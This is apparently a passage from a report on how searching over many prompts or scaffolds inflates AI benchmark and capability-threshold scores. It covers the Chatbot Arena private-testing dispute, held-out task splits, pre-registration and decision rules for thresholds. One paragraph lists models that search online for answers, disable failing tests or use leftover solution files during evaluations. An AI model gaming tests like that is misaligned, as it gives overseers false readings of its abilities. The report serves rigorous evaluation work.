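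Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. The table shows six of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
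| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the benchmarks with 50 tasks, even though one of them has only seven entries. A clear leader needs little correction even on a small benchmark, as the telecom tasks show.

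To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the entries and corrected their scores using only one half, then compared the corrected scores with the entries' scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks because each ranking used only half the tasks.

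In a separate simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true success rates were known, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The root-mean-square error for a single benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, partly because the correction does not remove luck shared by all the entries.

RULER also assumes that the leaderboard shows every entry that competed. If a developer tests 20 versions privately and publishes one, the other 19 are left out of the resampling. Xu and colleagues list such selective reporting among the biases their method does not cover.

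### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The platform converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, under which a model with a lead of D points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 10 points therefore means winning 51.4% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

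Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the platform and could choose to publish only the best result. From January to March 2025, they sampled about 5,900 matchups and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic groups. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

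One re-analysis simulated a company that tests several versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. With 20 versions, the published score was about 50 points above the average version's. An earlier draft of the paper put the gain at 100 points.

Singh and colleagues then tried this on the real platform. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it was probably real.

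Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and said this gain disappears as new users vote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the team, argues that the bias from picking the best of M versions with n votes each is proportional to √(log M / n), and calls this number tiny for at least 3,000 votes and at most 50 versions. The note also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

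### How much of the gain is luck

For 50 versions and 3,000 votes, √(log M / n) is 0.036, which must be multiplied by a constant to convert it to Arena points. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Multiplying this by 2.25, the expected maximum of 50 standard normal values, gives an inflation of 14 points for identical versions. Replacing 2.25 with the common approximation √(2 ln M) gives 18 points. Arena's own estimate of 11 points is in the same range.

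How much 14 points matters depends on how close the models' scores are. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model would beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. A gain of 14 points would therefore move a model up about five places but barely change how often users prefer its answers.

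If the versions differ in true score, most of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula for unequal configurations splits the gain into luck and real improvement. The table shows both parts after 3,000 votes per version, and the luck that remains if the winner receives another 3,000 votes and the platform averages all 6,000.

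| Versions tested | Luck after 3,000 votes | Luck after 3,000 more votes | Real improvement over the average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 identical | 13 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| 50 identical | 14 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| 27 with a spread of 20 points | 4 points | 2 points | 38 points |
| 50 with a spread of 20 points | 4 points | 2 points | 43 points |

Arena is therefore right that a gain of 50 points would consist mostly of real differences between models, and that the part due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias, but only the smaller part, due to luck, is a winner's curse, because a model that voters truly prefer by 40 points deserves the higher score.

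Arena's claim that the bias quickly goes to zero is too strong if the published score includes the votes used to pick the winner. With 50 identical versions, it would take about 40,000 new votes to bring the inflation below 1 point. The inflation is largest when the score first appears, which is when it attracts the most attention. Arena used to announce scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. At that point, the inflation for 50 identical versions would be about 17 points. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Those votes would halve the inflation, but counting only new votes would remove it immediately.

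Singh and colleagues are right that private testing distorts comparisons between companies, even when the gain is real. A company that publishes the best of 27 versions tends to outrank an equally capable one that submits a single version. For an evaluator, this is the difference between a configuration's own success rate and procedure performance, which depends on how much the company searched.

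New votes also cannot remove adaptation to the platform itself. Each private test gives the developer more prompts from Arena users, and many of these prompts recur. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU did not improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the effect on the real leaderboard is unknown.

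Developers can also exploit luck without private testing, by openly submitting copies of a model. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 2026 and found that some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. Under their remedy, each developer ranks its own models, and no model may receive a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. A second copy no longer helps, because the developer must rank the copies without knowing which will be lucky. An evaluator gets similar protection by naming the main configuration before running the test.

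### ImageNet and Kaggle

Before language models, many researchers worried that years of reuse had made standard test sets unreliable. Two studies in 2019 found that reuse had done much less damage than these researchers had feared.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets, built by closely following the original procedures, for two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. The paper's explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new images were probably slightly harder.

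Data from the competition site Kaggle avoid this problem, because Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in contests with as many as 35,000 submissions. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of the top 10% of submissions differed by at most about 1 point.

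In one of these contests, which involved predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the best submissions were about 1 point too high. That is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Roelofs and colleagues also found more gaps that were large relative to the expected noise than chance would produce. These gaps were typically under 1 point, and the researchers concluded that mild overfitting may have occurred but did not change which submissions were good.

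*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches over the settings of machine-learning models. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, meaning that they did not end with a worse configuration than one they had already found. This provides little evidence about whether the winning scores were accurate, because a search can choose well and still report an inflated score.

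### Why reuse did so little harm

Large test sets explain much of this result. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets usually contain at least 10,000 examples. In the running example, using 10,000 tasks instead of 50 would cut the inflation from 12.1 points to 0.9. The insurance contest had about 60,000 public examples and 24,500 submissions. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the best public score would have been less than 1 point too high.

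*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similarity between models also reduces score inflation. Competitors often use the same software and methods, so their models tend to fail on the same examples. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is about a third of what it would be if the errors were independent.

The first explanation does not apply to capability suites with 50 tasks, as the Kaggle data suggest. Four of the five accuracy contests with unusually large gaps had very little test data. One had only 90 public examples, another had 209 private examples, a third had 100 private examples, and the fourth took all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not attribute these gaps to adaptive overfitting, since small samples are noisy anyway, but an evaluator who reports the top score would be misled whether the gap came from overfitting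 or noise. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which no suite of long agent tasks is likely to reach.

Similarity may still help when the configurations are near-identical prompts, but probably less when they are scaffolds with different tools. Elicitation also gives the search more information than Kaggle contestants had. The contestants could see the test questions but not the answers, and they learned only a total score from each submission. A model improving a scaffold can often read the full record of each failed task.

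The ImageNet result is also less reassuring for a capability threshold than for a ranking. The models kept their order on the new images, but their accuracy fell, and whether a model meets a fixed threshold depends on its score. A model could stay in first place on a new set of tasks and still fall below a threshold it had met on the original set.

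## Guidance documents and developers' reports

Government institutes and researchers have begun to publish guidance on how evaluators should search for a good configuration and report its score. Most of this guidance is voluntary. Its most useful advice is to take the reported score from tasks that the search never used, but this is hard to do with only a few dozen tasks.

### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

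*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives the clearest version of this advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group's earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. AISI describes the document as the Network's first best-practice guidance and says it is meant to support third-party evaluators.

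Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on different tasks from those behind the reported score. The Network calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation", but gives no figures for how often it happens. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for manual experiments and a first look at how the model behaves.
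- A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing configurations. This is the search set.
- An evaluation set with 20% to 30% of the tasks, which nobody looks at during tuning. This is the held-out set.

The Network offers these percentages as a starting point. In a footnote, it calls them a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set typically matters more than its share.

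The document does not cover tests of agents, although the Network says that its practices also apply to many of them. Agents raise further questions about scaffolds, reliability and the isolated environments they run in. For these, the Network refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*.

### The suggested split on a 50-task suite

In a suite of 50 tasks, 20% to 30% is only 10 to 15 tasks. The table compares four ways of splitting such a suite, leaving out the few exploratory tasks. As in earlier examples, 20 configurations have true rates that average 30% with a spread of 5 points, and their errors are independent. The last column gives the chance that a configuration with a true rate of 30% reaches the 40% danger threshold on the held-out tasks.

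| Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Winner's average true rate | 95% interval of the held-out score | Chance of a lucky 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 35.3% | ±28 points | 35% |
| 35 | 15 | 35.1% | ±23 points | 28% |
| 25 | 25 | 34.5% | ±18 points | 19% |
| 15 | 35 | 33.6% | ±15 points | 14% |

The first two rows follow the Network's percentages. Their held-out scores are unbiased but too imprecise for most decisions about a threshold. Showing that the winner's true rate exceeds 40%, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim, would require it to solve at least 8 of 10 tasks or 10 of 15. A configuration with a true rate of 55% does so only 10% of the time with 10 tasks and 26% with 15. Showing that the rate is below 40% would require the winner to solve at most 1 of 10 tasks or 2 of 15, and a configuration with a true rate of 30% scores that low only about one time in seven.

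An even split is better here because it narrows the interval by 5 to 10 points and lowers the winner's true rate by less than a point. A large tuning share makes more sense when an evaluator trains a model on the tuning data, because fitting many parameters takes much more data than choosing among 20 configurations.

The suggested percentages work well on large suites. With 1,000 tasks, the held-out set has 200 to 300, and the interval is ±5 or ±6 points. Showing reliably that a system with a 30% success rate is below a 40% threshold takes about 140 held-out tasks, so a suite that follows the Network's split would need 470 to 700 tasks. The footnote's point about absolute size therefore also applies to the evaluation set, at least when the result will be compared with a threshold.

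On a small suite, a large fall from the tuning score to the final score is weak evidence of overfitting, though evaluators sometimes treat it as a sign of it. Suppose all 20 configurations have a true rate of 30%, and the evaluator searches on 35 tasks and tests the winner on the other 15. Luck alone inflates the winner's search score by about 14 points, and the final score has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The score will fall by 25 points or more about one time in five, even without overfitting.

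The exploratory set can also mislead. The Network suggests using it to check that the model is running properly, by comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This can catch a severe fault, such as a model that returns garbled text, but not a moderate one, because a properly running model with a true rate of 60% will solve two or fewer of five tasks about 32% of the time. The published score may also have been inflated by a search. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the results match would then be aiming for a score the model cannot reliably reach.

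### Should a split be compulsory?

In 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus tried to establish which practices evaluators could agree on. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the group's method as a pre-registered Delphi consultation, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' responses. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the group has since published its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results.

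The main argument for a compulsory split between search tasks and scoring tasks is that outsiders can check it. They only need to know which tasks the search used and which produced the final score, but a statistical correction depends on a complete log of the search and on assumptions about the errors. A fixed rule also prevents evaluators from seeing a score they like and then deciding that a separate test was unnecessary.

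The main argument against it is that it loses precision on small suites. In the example with 50 tasks, an even split gives an interval of ±18 points. If the evaluator used all 50 tasks for the search and then applied Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, the interval for the winner's true rate would be only about ±8 points. But if the prior is wrong, the narrower interval can be centered on the wrong value.

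Another objection is that a split weakens the search, making evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability. In this example, giving up half the tasks lowers the winner's true rate only slightly, from 35.7% to 34.5%. The loss could matter more for skills that show up on only a few tasks in the suite.

A compulsory split would also do nothing for an evaluator who fixed a single configuration in advance, because no selection took place. Cost is also a concern for outside evaluators, who often have small budgets, and the International Network leaves open which practices they should prioritize when they can't afford them all. It recommends a three-way split only "where possible", with percentages that depend on the case. A requirement that applied only to scores selected from several candidates would meet some of these objections, but small suites would still produce imprecise results.

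### Keeping a record of the search

AISI's elicitation checklist encourages a broad search. It covers detecting and fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools, and trying every prompting technique that could improve performance. Each additional technique is another chance to get a high score by luck, so the other half of the checklist, on experimental design, is also necessary. It covers an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study, and precautions against data leakage, which occurs when information about the test tasks reaches the people or models designing the configuration.

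AISI's researchers share negative as well as positive results with colleagues so that others do not repeat failed work. This also helps with the winner's curse, because statistical corrections need a complete log of attempts. However, AISI describes the practice as internal knowledge sharing, which does not by itself disclose the failed attempts to outside readers.

The International Network asks evaluators to keep a more detailed record, including each change they made, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep the settings they discarded, explain their final choice, and label each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. A reader with this log could count the configurations and see whether the reported score came from the search set. If the log included results for every task, the reader could also estimate the inflation by resampling the maximum.

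Labels are particularly important when something goes wrong in the final test. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and to consider rerunning the parts of an evaluation that a fault affected. Rerunning them is sensible because a crash is little evidence of the model's ability, but it can raise the score if evaluators look for faults only among the failures. If a configuration has a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator mistakes a fifth of its ordinary failures for technical faults and reruns them once, the expected score rises to 34.2%.

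Some successes are invalid too. The Network lists cases in which models search online for the answers, disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. Removing these successes lowers the score. The evaluator can limit bias in both directions by defining faults and cheating before the final test, then applying the definitions to both successful and failed runs. If a transcript from the final test leads the evaluator to improve the prompt, those tasks have become part of the search, and the evaluator needs new tasks to test the revised prompt.

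AISI also uses elicitation to study what attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power could achieve. This requires a separate estimate of procedure performance for each kind of attacker. An expert team's best configuration may be a poor guide to what a novice who would never find it could achieve, and may understate what a better-funded team could do.

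AISI also sees elicitation as a possible way to forecast the abilities of later models with few resources. If careful prompting brings out an ability now, a future model may show it without such help. A winner's inflated score would make the forecast place the ability closer than it is.

### Registering a plan in advance

Pre-registration means recording a study's plan before collecting the results. *PREP-Eval*, short for "Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations", is a step-by-step guide for AI tests. In the last step of *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators submit a final report that documents and explains any departure from the registered plan.

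The International Network's glossary describes pre-registration as best practice. In its version, the team documents, reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts its report of the results, before starting to set up the model.

Nobody can list in advance the configurations that an adaptive search will write in response to failures, but the evaluator can register the procedure: the search method, the budget, the rule for choosing the winner, the held-out tasks and the analysis of the final score. A fixed budget keeps the evaluator from stopping on a lucky score. If the search runs longer than planned, the evaluator should report the extension as a deviation.

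One of PREP-Eval's example scenarios shows why the registered analysis must include a re-test. In it, evaluators search for prompts that make the language model GPT-3 produce a high rate of false statements. Suppose the search tried 100 prompts, with 20 answers to each, and every prompt's true rate of false statements was 30%. With independent errors, the worst prompt would show a rate of about 57%. Registering the plan would not change this number. It would help only if the plan required new answers from the chosen prompt, and new questions if the claim was meant to cover other questions.

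A registered plan can't prevent concealment either, because an evaluator could run a private search first and register only the last part of it. Pre-registration therefore works best when someone outside the team can check when the evaluator first had access to the model and compare the run log with the plan.

### Which success rate the interval describes

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been writing its own guidance through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers both language models and agents, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network built on this draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards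 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) summarises a separate NIST report on the statistics and distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is the success rate on the larger population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes task noise.

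In the earlier example, half of the 50 tasks had a 10% chance of success and half had 50%. With one run of each task, the 95% interval is about ±11 points for benchmark accuracy and ±13 for generalized accuracy. With ten runs each, it is about ±4 and ±7 points. An evaluator who then reported ±4 points would correctly state the uncertainty for those 50 tasks but understate it for the wider ability that a capability threshold usually concerns.

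NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also found that the usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

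NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. They can also separate task noise from run noise. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On the first set, which asks about small tables of data, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the second set, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty, but the AI models were less consistent on each one. Repeating runs would therefore steady the score more on the second set, while adding new questions would help more on the first.

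None of these intervals corrects for selection on its own, so an interval around the highest of 20 scores is still centred on an inflated score. A mixed model could help if the evaluator fitted it to the results of all 20 configurations and treated their true rates as draws from a common distribution. It would then pull the winner's estimate towards the average, much as empirical Bayes does, and would have the same weaknesses.

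### What published results disclose

Good guidance helps readers only if evaluators publish enough to show whether they followed it. *STREAM* (2025) proposes a standard for the model reports in which AI developers describe their tests, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is meant to help developers present their results clearly and help outsiders judge whether a report has enough detail to assess a test's rigor. A report could meet such a standard and still contain an inflated score, but readers would have a better chance of noticing.

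Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends openness by default. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that disclosure should let others assess the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, replicate it. Full openness can weaken held-out tests, because published tasks may end up in a model's training data or guide the next search. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. Evaluators can publish the record of their search, including failed configurations, while keeping the held-out tasks private. For tests of dangerous skills, some prompts and tools may also be too hazardous to publish.

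Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how much evaluators disclose. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, built a reporting framework from the recommendations, and applied part of it to about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature, token limit or prompt template.

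When Reuel and colleagues compared paired reports from a developer and a third party, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers 0.0%. The missing fields don't mean that the scores are wrong. The records come from a community repository, so some fields may be blank because nobody copied the details from the original report.

Even a complete set of these fields would not reveal a winner's curse. A developer could state the exact prompt, temperature and token limit of a configuration without mentioning that it was the best of 200. The full framework includes an item on splits and held-out data, but Reuel and colleagues left process decisions, such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing, to pre-registration systems. They wanted to avoid asking for information that published reports rarely contain, because such demands had discouraged people from using earlier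 reporting tools. This makes their framework easier to adopt, but it would tend to miss the history of a search.

Outside checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The winner's curse could explain some of these differences, since a developer who picks the best of many configurations tends to report a higher score than an outsider who runs only one. But the outsider may also have used a worse scaffold or a smaller token budget, in which case both scores could be accurate for their own configurations. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the developer's exact configuration on new tasks.

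### From a reported score to a threshold

Some of these ideas appear in the rules for the most capable models. The International Network points out that, under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, model evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal and external validity. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions.

How well these requirements guard against the winner's curse depends on how evaluators show they have met them. If they test reproducibility on 50 fresh tasks, the winner in the running example would reach 42% again only about 5% of the time, so they would usually notice the error. They would not detect a score inflated by a lucky match between the configuration and the tasks if they only reran the same tasks.

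Independent evaluators could make such checks more common. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio. It also notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

A threshold also has to specify what the score measures, because OpenAI's framework assigns its levels to models, while an elicitation search tests a model and its scaffold together. AISI reports that the Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but not on the best way to do it. Until they do, two competent evaluators can test the same model with different search budgets and reach different conclusions about whether it has crossed a threshold.

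## Decision analysis for capability thresholds

A search can distort a threshold decision in two opposite directions. If luck inflates the winning score, the evaluator may declare the threshold crossed when the true success rate is below it, which is a spurious trigger. If the search stops before finding the best configuration, the evaluator may miss a real crossing, which is a missed trigger. The two errors sometimes nearly cancel, but only by coincidence.

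### Why the two errors need not cancel

Suppose again that an evaluator tests 20 configurations with independent errors and true rates that average 30%. This time, the 20 are a random sample from a space of 1,000, and the highest true rate among the 1,000 is the model's attainable capability. The table shows the averages (in percent) from the normal formulas for different spreads of true rates.

| Spread of true rates | Search tasks | Winner's search score | Winner's true rate | Attainable capability | Search score minus attainable capability |
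|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | 42 | 30 | 30 | +12 |
| 5 points | 50 | 45 | 36 | 46 | −1 |
| 5 points | 200 | 41 | 38 | 46 | −5 |
| 10 points | 50 | 52 | 46 | 62 | −10 |

In the second row, the search score almost equals the attainable capability because the inflation and the shortfall nearly cancel. The third row has the same configurations but four times as many tasks. The extra tasks remove much of the inflation but not the shortfall, so the search score is 5 points too low. An evaluator who relied on the errors cancelling would therefore get a less accurate score by adding tasks.

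The winning configuration's true success rate cannot exceed the model's attainable capability, so its held-out score estimates a lower bound on what the model can do. That score can still be too high by chance, so the lower end of its confidence interval is the safer figure to use. The upper end bounds only the winner's own rate, not the rate of any better configuration that the search missed.

Measured capability can fall far short when the token budget is too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. On three of the benchmarks, which cover mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work, scores kept rising well past the usual limits. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of a set of hacking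 tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tried 20 prompts with a limit of 1 million tokens each would have missed all of these successes.

### Which claims the evidence supports

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task. McFadyen and colleagues mention that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Failures on other attempts don't matter, because the claim is only that the model can do it. The evaluator still has to rule out leaked answers and lucky guesses. If 20 configurations guess at a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one will almost certainly get it right.

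A claim about a success rate needs fresh trials. If a model succeeds in one of five runs, the 95% interval for its success rate on that task is 0.5% to 72%. If it fails all five, the interval still reaches 52%, so a few failures can't rule out the ability.

For a user who can check the result and try again, the relevant measure is pass@k on fresh tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* uses pass@k for attacks that can restart from the same point, such as taking apart a local copy of a program, and the single-attempt rate for attacks that change the target, such as guessing passwords on a site that locks the account. The threshold has to use the same measure as the score. If a model has a 30% chance on every task, its pass@10 is 97%, so comparing pass@10 with a threshold meant for single attempts could put the model over the threshold even when its single-attempt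 rate is well below it.

### Attackers search too

Some of the gain from trying many configurations is realistic, because people who misuse a model will also try many approaches and keep what works. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, an attacker's agent started with a 58% success rate on the test tasks. Eight hours of computing on one H100 GPU, costing less than $36, raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than simply retrying, so even pass@k can understate what an attacker could achieve.

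The 40% figure is somewhat inflated by selection, since the study picked the best result for each method on just 36 test tasks. But most of the gain is probably real, because the attacker can check each answer and repeat the process on every new task.

The argument doesn't justify reporting the winner's search score, because an attacker who runs the search in the second row of the table also gets a configuration that succeeds 36% of the time on the next target, not 45%. A held-out test already measures the real part of the winner's lead, and pass@k measures the further gain from retrying.

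Retrying helps much less when attackers can't tell whether they have succeeded. Suppose an attempt has probability a of being correct and passing the attacker's check, and probability b of being wrong but passing anyway. An attacker who retries until something passes ends up with a correct result with probability

a / (a + b)

If 30% of attempts are correct, and the check accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, this limit is 30/37, or 81%. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are correct, the limit is 9%. With no check, the attacker takes the first attempt, and the success rate stays at 30% or 1%.

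In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming. They accepted the first program that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set on it. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the basic tests. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit applies to any model when the check is imperfect.

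Taking the most common answer is a poor substitute for checking each answer, because it tends to miss correct answers that the model produces only rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems on which correct answers were this rare.

The benefit of larger token budgets also depends on feedback. In AISI's hacking tests, the models learned whether they had solved each task, so the results apply best to attackers who can see whether an exploit worked. AISI found that extra compute helped little where feedback was weak or absent. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

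This should only partly reassure an evaluator, for two reasons. Attackers who can't check the final result may still be able to find a good configuration beforehand by practising on similar problems with known answers. There may also be many attackers. If 100 people each make one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, even if none of them can check their work. If a single success would be a disaster, the evaluator has to consider the total number of attempts.

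### A rule with three outcomes

Comparing a score directly with a threshold forces a yes or no answer, even when the test is too small to support either. If the threshold is 40%, an evaluator who declares "not crossed" whenever the held-out score is below it will wrongly clear a configuration with a true rate of 45% about one time in five on a test of 50 fresh tasks.

A rule with three outcomes avoids this. The evaluator calculates a lower and an upper bound for the winner's success rate from the held-out score, each with a 5% chance of error, and then declares the threshold:

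- **crossed** if the lower bound is above the threshold;
- **not crossed** if the upper bound plus a margin for unsearched configurations is below the threshold;
- **undecided** otherwise.

The decision needs a margin only when the winner is below the threshold, because a better configuration could still be above it. If the winner is above the threshold, the best configuration must be too.

Measurement science has long used a similar rule. The metrology committee JCGM's (2012) guide to judging whether a product meets a specification shows one interval entirely within the permitted range and another that extends past the limit, and labels the second "conformity cannot be decided". Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023) propose the same three outcomes for scientific hypotheses in *REACT to NHST*, with "remain agnostic" as the third. They point out that an ordinary significance test can't distinguish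 evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence.

The table applies the rule to a 40% threshold using exact binomial bounds. The last column gives the chance of clearing a model whose winning configuration has a true rate of 30%.

| Held-out tasks | Margin | Crossed | Not crossed | Chance of clearing a 30% winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 points | 27 or more solved | 13 or fewer solved | 33% |
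| 50 | 5 points | 27 or more | 11 or fewer | 14% |
| 50 | 10 points | 27 or more | 9 or fewer | 4% |
| 200 | 0 points | 92 or more | 68 or fewer | 90% |
| 200 | 5 points | 92 or more | 58 or fewer | 41% |
| 200 | 10 points | 92 or more | 48 or fewer | 4% |

With 50 tasks and no margin, the rule would wrongly clear the 45% configuration less than 1% of the time. But it would flag the configuration as having crossed the threshold only about 13% of the time, and nearly all other results would be inconclusive. The evaluator therefore also needs a way to act on inconclusive results.

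### Weighing the costs of the two mistakes

Let P be the probability that the true rate is at or above the threshold. Let C_false be the cost of a spurious trigger, such as a needless delay, and C_missed the cost of a missed trigger. If the developer adds safeguards, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − P) × C_false. If it doesn't, the expected cost is P × C_missed. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

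P > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed trigger is nine times as harmful as a spurious one, the developer should act whenever P exceeds 10%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for allocating donated kidneys. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) derives it for approving production processes, and adds that the safety margins common in industry implicitly approximate such a rule.

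Suppose the winner solves 76 of 200 held-out tasks, or 38%, against a threshold of 40%. The bounds are 32% and 44%, so the result is undecided. To find P, the evaluator can start from a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the normal approximation gives

P = Φ((38 − 40) / 3.4) ≈ 28%

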